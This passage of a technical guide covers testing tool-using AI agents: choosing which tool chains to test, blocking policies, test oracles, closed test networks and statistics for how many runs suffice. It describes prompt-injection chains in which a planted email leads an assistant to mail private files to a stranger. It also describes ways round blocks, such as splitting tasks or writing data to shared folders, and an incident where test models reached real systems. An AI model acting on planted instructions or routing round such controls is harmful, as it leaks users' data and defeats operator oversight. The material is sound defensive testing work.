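| list_events, post_message | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| query_database, post_message | 200 | 1 | 1% | 200 | 1 | 2 |

The next tests go to chains similar to the one that failed twice, because whatever caused its failures may also affect them. Exploration needs no separate rule, because an untested chain starts with a high estimate and each pass lowers the estimate for the chain that just ran. If the email chain passes another 19 runs, its score drops to 2.4, and the calendar chain moves ahead of it.

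A starting estimate of 50% is too high for most chains. The method allows other starting values, so a team that expects failure rates around 5% could start as if it had already seen one failure in 20 runs. The calendar chain's score would then start at 0.25 instead of 2.5.

To check that the estimates stabilize, Elyasaf and colleagues ran 50,000 tests on the message program, with 121 classes. The uncertainty almost vanished for classes with at least 1,000 tests each, the only ones they included. A team with 1,000 runs in total will have much rougher estimates. The experiment didn't test whether the method finds more faults than a fixed plan.

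If an attacker can trigger a chain, a falling estimate is a reason to reword the attack before moving on. If no class produces failures any more, Elyasaf and colleagues conclude only that the current classes are no longer useful for finding faults. A tester who still suspects faults should define new classes.

### What to retest after a change

Adding one tool to the assistant's twelve creates 2n + 1 = 25 new transitions. A six-call test that alternates between the new tool and old ones can cover five of them, so five such tests can cover all 25.

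The labels show which dangerous patterns the new tool completes. Suppose it is list_events, which returns both strangers' invitations and the user's own notes. Counting by purpose, the assistant now has four input tools, five private-data tools and three outbound tools. The number of matching triples rises from 36 to 60, so 24 are new. At ten runs for each new triple, five for each of the five transition tests and one for each of the 30 common chains, testing the new tool takes 240 + 25 + 30 = 295 runs. The common chains need retesting because adding a tool description to the prompt can change how the model uses the old tools.

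A change to one of the twelve existing tools affects 23 transitions and every dangerous pattern that includes the tool. After a repair, Elyasaf and colleagues reset the counts for all classes, which is cautious but discards everything the team has learned. Amland's team was more selective, replaying all of a transaction's tests only if that transaction had shown more than four functional errors. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (2019) describes a method called *Risk-Based Test Case Prioritization Using Fuzzy Expert Systems*, which also uses risk to select and order repeat tests, so that testers find faults in risky components earlier.

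A model upgrade is different because it can affect every chain. The labels and the data paths found in the tools' code remain valid, but every pass rate came from the old model, so the testers should run all four quotas again and use the old results only to decide the order. Starting with the dangerous chains makes sense because a serious failure there would stop the release before the testers do the other 600 runs.

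Agents vary from run to run, so one new failure after an upgrade proves little, and testers have to compare failure rates. They also may not know that the model has changed. Bhardwaj describes a scenario in which a provider silently updates the model behind a customer support agent, and the share of tickets it routes correctly falls from 93% to 71%. The team learns of the drop only from complaints. If the team had run 20 routing tests every day and raised an alarm at five or more failures, it would have had about a 73% chance of noticing on the first day, with false alarms on about 1% of normal days.

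### Forbidding combinations

A team can forbid a dangerous combination instead of testing it. Suppose a rule stops the assistant from calling send_email, post_message or http_request once it has called any of its four private-data tools. The rule forbids 348 of the 1,728 triples (20%) and 55% of all six-call chains. One of the forbidden triples is search_files, read_file, send_email, so the assistant can no longer send Dana her summary.

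*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that applies such rules automatically. Each tool has a policy that includes its sensitivity level (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether it can send data out, and which parts of the network it may run in. Before a session starts, the program combines the policies of all the requested tools, keeps the strictest value for each setting, and rejects the set of tools if their policies conflict. During the session, it tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent actually reads.

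The strict mode allows tools to work together only if they have the same sensitivity level. The looser mode lets levels mix but still keeps anything above Public away from tools that send data out. The researchers tried both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 policies.

| Combinations | Total | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
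| Sets of three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Chains of two calls | 1,024 | 68.8% | 31.4% |
| Chains of three calls | 32,768 | 88.8% | 46.0% |
| Chains of six calls | 1.07 billion | 99.4% | 71.2% |

The first two rows are the paper's main results, which count unordered sets of different policies rather than chains. Several tools can share a policy, and an agent can call the same tool twice, so the share of chains blocked is lower than the share of sets blocked at the same length. The last three rows apply the paper's rules to its catalogue, counting order and repeats, and assume that a tool can always follow itself.

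In this catalogue, every blocked set of three policies contains a blocked pair, so the rise from 79.2% to 95.5% doesn't reflect conflicts that appear only among three policies. Such conflicts can occur, for example if one tool may run in network zones 1 and 2, another in 2 and 3, and a third in 1 and 3. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three. The program therefore checks the whole set, not just each pair.

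Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages also depend on how this catalogue spreads its policies over the sensitivity levels. The largest group of tools that can work together in strict mode has 13 tools, so the number of chains still grows about as fast as for an agent with 13 tools. About 6.6 million six-call chains remain in strict mode and 309 million in the looser mode, so a team using either mode still has to choose which chains to test.

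### What the block costs, and how to test it

In both modes, the policy for sending email conflicts with all 15 other policies. An agent also can't search the web and edit a file in the same session, because the search tools count as outbound and the file tools count as Confidential. That would seriously restrict a coding agent, and 22 of the 32 tools imitate a coding agent's tools.

One of the paper's examples seems inconsistent with its published rules. In it, an agent reads public documents, queries a database, runs a script and posts a summary to Slack, a team chat service. The session completes normally because all the data is public. But the catalogue classes the database tool as Confidential and the Slack tool as outbound, so under those rules the first check would reject the session before it began.

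Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, since a team can notice a blocked task and refine the policy but can't undo a leak. This is a good argument for strict defaults on sensitive data, but it is weaker if people respond to frequent blocks by switching the system off or moving the work to an agent without one. The evaluation counted combinations and walked through three scenarios, so it didn't measure how many real tasks would fail.

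The researchers suggest splitting a blocked task into smaller chains, each with its own check. For the office assistant, one session could save a summary of the budget notes to a file, and a second could email it. Because the file carries information between the sessions, testers need to check that it keeps the sensitivity level of the notes. Otherwise, splitting the task is a way around the block.

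A block also needs its own tests. The program's decision depends only on the policies, so a script can check all 560 sets of three without running a model. Checking enforcement takes real tool calls, but the script can make these too. For each forbidden pair, the testers should try at least one call that the program must stop. They should also try some permitted tasks that it must let through.

Testers should also check that the tool descriptions behind the policies are accurate. The catalogue describes its shell tool as internal-only, and the looser mode lets an agent use it with the file reader. If that shell can reach the internet, the agent could read a confidential file and send it out without breaking any rule. Trying to contact an outside server from the shell would reveal the mistake.

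Only the runs that show how the agent reacts to a refusal need a model, for example to see whether it writes the blocked data to a shared folder instead. A refusal halfway through a task can also leave work unfinished, such as when the agent has deleted an old file but not yet saved the new one.

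## How can a tester make an agent run a chosen chain, and how many runs are enough?

To test a particular chain, a tester can run it without the model, use the model only for the last step, or write a request and see whether the agent follows the chain. If the model is involved, the tester also has to decide how many runs are enough.

### Three levels of test

For example, in the chain read_email, read_file, send_email, a planted email could get the assistant to send a private file to a stranger.

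At the first level, a script calls the three tools in order with arguments the tester has chosen. This shows whether send_email accepts an outside address and whether any rule blocks the last call. It is also the cheapest way to find harm that depends on earlier calls, such as the loss of the archived contract. Tools mostly behave the same way every time, so one run per chain is often enough, and a script can try all 1,728 triples without paying for a model. But the script can't show whether the model would ever make these calls.

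At the second level, the tester replays the first calls. The model receives a history with the user's request, the planted email as the result of read_email, and the private text as the result of read_file, and then chooses the next call. If it chooses send_email with the stranger's address in 12 of 100 tries, the tester estimates the probability of that step, given this history, at 12%. Each try takes one model query.

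Replay also reduces the number of runs needed to study rare failures. Suppose the assistant opens the private file in 2% of runs with the planted email, and sends it out in 5% of those. The whole chain then occurs in about one run in 1,000. If the tester runs the first part 200 times and replays the second part 200 times, the assistant should open the file about 4 times in the first set and send it out about 10 times in the second. Multiplying the two rates gives the rate for the whole chain only if the replayed histories resemble the ones in which the agent really opened the file.

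At the third level, the tester gives the agent an ordinary request, such as "please deal with this morning's email", and lets it run from start to finish. Only this level shows how often the agent follows the chain and what happens when it does.

| Level | What the tester fixes | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools without the model | every call and argument | whether the chain is possible and what it changes | whether the agent would run it |
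| Replayed start | the first calls and their results | how often the model takes the next step | how often the agent gets that far |
| Natural request | the request and the environment | how often the whole chain occurs and fails | much about chains the agent rarely takes |

Running the script first makes sense because it removes chains that the tools make impossible, so the tester can save full runs for the rest.

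### Writing a request that leads to the chain

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, tested how well automatically written requests steer agents in ten workflows where several agents hand tasks to each other. Their program reads each workflow's code and lists which tools each agent may and may not use, and which agents it can hand tasks to. A language model then writes a user request for each item without naming the tool or the agent. If the trace doesn't show the intended call, the model tries again based on what happened, up to five times.

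In one workflow, the goal was to get a general assistant to hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three requests asked for help in Spanish, and the general assistant answered them itself. The fourth added "or connect me with someone who can assist in Spanish", and the general assistant handed over.

According to the paper's abstract, agents made 54 of 75 permitted tool connections and 36 of 48 handovers. The results table has 45 of 65 and 31 of 41, and only the table's figures fit the paper's total of 403 items. Both sets of figures give rates of about 70% for tools and 75% for handovers. In the four workflows where every tool was at most one handover away, the requests reached all seven permitted connections. Many of the misses involved tools two handovers away, or items that the code listed as tools but the test program couldn't call as tools.

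The researchers also wrote requests meant to make agents use forbidden tools. In 23 of 248 cases (9.3%), spread over six workflows, the agent attempted the forbidden call. For example, a request for recent viral posts could lead a social media agent to try a web search it wasn't permitted to run. The other 225 cases don't prove that the restrictions hold, because each had only a few attempts with one small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Similarly, reaching a permitted tool once in up to five attempts doesn't show how often the agent would use it.

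These connections join agents to tools or to other agents, but never one tool to another. The office assistant is a single agent with 12 tools, so it has only 12 connections, and 12 tests with one call each would cover them all without running a chain. To apply the method to chains, a tester could instead list the 144 transitions and accept a request only when the trace shows both calls in order. If the two tools share a carrier, the trace should also show that the second call used what the first call left there.

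When the agent leaves the intended chain, the tester can't count the run as a pass for that chain. When Wu and colleagues rewrote requests that spell out the steps, the share of runs that stayed on the intended chain rose from 27% to 95%. At those rates, a tester would need about 1,110 attempts to get 300 usable runs with the original requests and about 315 with the rewritten ones.

Attack tests need a different rule. If the assistant reads the planted email and declines to open the private file, the run passes even though the assistant left the chain, because declining is the right behaviour. The run is unusable only if the assistant never read the email. The user's request also can't include the dangerous step, because then the user would have asked for it.

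### Deciding whether a run failed

An *oracle* is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. Some oracles check effects, such as whether the test mail server received the private text, a script left its marker on the disk, or any copy of the contract remains. Others check the trace, for example whether any outgoing call included the stranger's address in its arguments.

Checking both the effect and the trace is safer, because each check can miss things. If the assistant tries to send the file but mistypes the address, an effect check finds no leak, although the next run might succeed. If the assistant calls run_code with a script that sends the file, the trace may show only the call to run_code, and only the network log shows the leak. Searching for an exact marker can also miss a leak if the assistant summarises the file before sending it.

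A trace check can also accept a useless answer. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a tool return malformed data and passed a run if the agent called the tool, didn't crash, gave the user a substantial reply and didn't show the raw error. Every run passed, but the agent sometimes turned the malformed data into plausible-looking content. An oracle would have to compare the reply with the tool's output to catch this.

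For forbidden calls, their definition of coverage requires positive evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt. A trace without a forbidden call is not enough, because the agent may never have reached a point where the restriction applied.

An oracle can also be too strict. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations mentions a run that failed the test as written although the agent had found a better solution for the user. A tester who wants to know whether Dana got the right summary shouldn't fail the assistant for opening an extra file. The sequence of tool calls should affect the result only when the tester wants to examine the sequence itself.

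### Simulated tools and a closed network

When a test of a dangerous chain triggers the failure with real tools, the assistant emails a real file to a real address or runs a stranger's script on a working computer. The tests therefore need a mail server that delivers nothing, a web server that the tester controls, made-up private data, and a disk that the tester resets before each run so that a script left by one run cannot make the next one fail.

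They also need a network with no outside access, since code executed through run_code may bypass the simulated mail tool and contact a server directly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that misconfigured tests had let Claude models break into the systems of three real organisations, although the models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

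Before every batch of runs, a tester can make the first check by running a short script inside the test environment that tries to reach outside addresses. An instruction in the prompt can't replace this check.

A simulated service may behave differently from the real one, for example by accepting an email that the real mail server would reject. For harmless chains, testers can catch such differences with scripts that call the real services from a test account.

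### What five runs and 300 runs show

Wu and colleagues accept a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. An agent that follows the chain only 55% of the time would still pass about 5% of five-run tests (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence, five successes in five runs show only that the success rate is above about 55%.

Five successes in a row are even weaker evidence if the tester has tried several wordings. If ten different requests each work 55% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will succeed five times in a row. The tester should measure the chosen request again on fresh runs, as Wu and colleagues did with ten runs each for a sample of 200 chains.

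For failures, the calculation runs the other way. If a chain fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works well from about 30 runs.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
| --- | --- |
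| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure to bound one chain's failure rate near 1%. That means 10,800 runs for the 36 dangerous triples that the labels identify by purpose, and 518,400 for all 1,728 triples. Testing the 36 triples would cost $324 at the 3 cents per trial in Bhardwaj's experiments, but $54,000 to $162,000 at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model.

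The budget in the previous section allowed ten runs for each of 40 dangerous chains. If all 400 runs are clean, the average failure rate across the chains is below about 0.75%, but any single chain could still fail in up to 26% of runs. Ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing a chain that fails 20% of the time, but only a 10% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

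For ordinary chains, some failures are tolerable, and the tester wants to know whether the pass rate meets a target. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, calculates a confidence interval for the true pass rate. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above the target, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. Under AgentAssay's release rule, a person decides inconclusive cases.

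With an observed pass rate p̂ in n runs, the interval (known as the Wilson interval) is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Bhardwaj's examples use a target of 85% and an observed rate of 90%. The printed intervals are slightly off, but the verdicts are right.

| Passes | Interval in the paper | Recalculated interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
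| 45 of 50 | 78.9% to 95.8% | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.6% | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.3% to 93.5% | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

The last case is very close, since 179 passes would have been inconclusive. An agent that never fails needs only 22 runs to meet the same target.

A tester can't keep adding runs and recalculating this interval until it gives the desired verdict, because each recalculation is another chance of a false verdict. Sequential testing accounts for these repeated checks. After each run, the tester updates a score that compares two possible pass rates, and stops when the score reaches a limit.

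In another of Bhardwaj's examples, the agent should pass 90% of runs, and the test should detect a drop to 80%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Each success changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118, and each failure changes it by ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ +0.693. The agent passes when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25 and fails when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89. An agent that starts with 20 successes in a row therefore passes, and one that starts with five failures in a row fails. Each failure cancels about six successes.

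The paper reports that sequential testing takes 52 runs on average for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. Those numbers don't match its formulas, which give about 54, 54 and 190. The 190 is also too high here, because the formula includes a factor of 2 meant for comparing two versions. For one agent and a fixed target, a standard calculation gives about 100, so sequential testing roughly halves the number of runs. Agents with rates between the good and bad ones need more runs, about 80 on average at 85%.

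In Bhardwaj's experiments the saving was 78%. That would fit agents that hardly ever failed, since they could stop after about 20 runs.

The method saves almost no runs on a dangerous chain that never fails. To tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of error either way, it needs 326 clean runs before it can pass the chain.

Bhardwaj's framework also turns each trace into 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and whether it met an error. In the experiments, comparing these numbers between versions detected 86% of changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. A change in the numbers shows only that the agent behaves differently, so a tester can use it to choose which chains to run again after an upgrade, but not to judge whether they have become worse.

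### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a tester compares all 36 dangerous chains before and after a model upgrade, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. If the upgrade changes nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%.

AgentAssay corrects for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. To count as significant, the smallest must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and the method stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. With 36 comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.0014.

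This makes it much harder to detect a change with few runs. Suppose a chain had no failures in ten runs before the upgrade. Four failures in ten runs afterwards would be significant (p ≈ 0.043) if this were the only comparison, but eight would be needed if it had the smallest p-value among 36 comparisons.

The correction suits pass rates on routine work. For a dangerous chain, a tester should not wait for eight leaks, because one confirmed leak shows that the chain can fail, whether or not the upgrade caused that leak.

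A tester who approves a release only if every chain completes 300 runs without a failure doesn't need this correction. If any chain fails at least 1% of the time, it has at most a 5% chance of completing its 300 runs without a failure, so the whole set has at most a 5% chance of passing. The tester does need the correction when some chains fail and they want to declare the others safe. To be 95% confident that separate claims about 36 chains are all true, the tester needs about 655 runs per chain without a failure, or 23,580 in total.

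The strict rule will also reject good agents. If each of the 36 chains fails once in 1,000 runs, getting through 10,800 runs without a failure is almost impossible. Allowing one failure per chain raises the number of runs each chain needs for the 1% bound from 299 to 473.

### Estimating the chains nobody has seen

All of this applies to chains the tester already knows about. Recorded runs can also hint at how many chains haven't appeared yet. Suppose 100 runs on typical requests produced 40 distinct chains, 20 of which appeared once and 8 twice. So many one-off chains suggest that more runs would keep producing new ones.

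Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing, with program behaviours as the species, and AgentAssay uses one of them for chains. The *Chao1 estimator* adds to the d distinct chains already seen an estimate of the unseen ones, calculated from the number seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

d + f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 65

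The log therefore suggests at least 65 chains, of which 25 are still unseen. To see why this is a minimum, let pᵢ be the probability of chain i in each run. After n runs, the expected numbers of chains seen never, once and twice are

f₀ = Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

f₁ = nΣpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

f₂ = ½n(n − 1)Σpᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that (Σaᵢbᵢ)² ≤ Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ². With aᵢ² = (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ and bᵢ² = pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻², it gives

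f₀ ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

The first factor is almost 1 for large n, and AgentAssay leaves it out. The two sides are equal only if all chains are equally likely. In any real log, some chains are much rarer than others, so the true number of unseen chains is higher than the formula gives.

The minimum applies to expected counts, but the counts in a single log also vary by chance. The usual 95% interval for this example is about 48 to 115.

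The same counts also give an estimate that is often more useful, the chance that the next run produces a new chain. The *Good-Turing estimator* for this chance is f₁/n, which is 20/100 = 20% here. So the tester has seen perhaps 62% of the chains (40 of 65), but those account for about 80% of runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that, if no error has appeared so far, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one. For an agent, this bound holds only if the tester counts a failed run of a chain already seen as something new, because the same chain can pass on one run and fail on another.

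Estimated coverage can fall even when testing goes well. If the next run produces a new chain, the tester has seen 41 distinct chains, 21 of them only once, and the estimated total rises to about 69. Estimated coverage then drops from 62% to 60%.

Böhme's own example shows how far off an early estimate can be. A *fuzzer*, a program that generates test inputs automatically, ran for a week on software that reads images. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths through the software, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was about 18% too high. This fuzzer uses earlier results to choose new inputs, so its runs aren't independent.

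Both estimators assume that runs are independent and that each chain's probability stays the same throughout. Runs are not independent if an earlier one leaves a file on the disk, and the probabilities change when the model is updated or a new kind of request arrives. The result also depends on what counts as the same chain. If the tester distinguishes chains by their arguments as well as their tools, almost every chain appears once and the estimate becomes very large.

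Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that such assumptions may not be reasonable for real programs. Their paper is a study plan with no results yet. They propose to test 12 estimators on artificial programs with a known answer and on 32 real programs. For the real programs, they plan to group the test inputs into longer or shorter periods, which shouldn't change the estimate much. A team can do a similar check on its own log by recording which chains occurred in each hour, then in each day, and applying the version of the estimator made for grouped data to both records. If the two estimated totals differ widely, neither is very reliable.

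### Why an attacker breaks the estimates

An attacker's email isn't a random draw from ordinary requests, so the estimate of 65 chains and the 20% chance of a new one don't apply to the chains it could trigger. Böhme likewise notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

The same applies to 300 runs of an attack test in which every attack fails. If the tester tried 30 wordings ten times each, the average success rate of those wordings is probably no more than about 1%. One of the 30 could still succeed a quarter of the time, and an attacker who finds it will use it every time. A wording the tester never tried could succeed even more often.

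Attackers can also repeat an attempt. If a planted email's true success rate is only 1% and attempts are independent, 100 emails have a 63% chance of at least one success. A failure rate that is tolerable for an occasional mistake may therefore be far too high for a leak that a stranger can trigger repeatedly.
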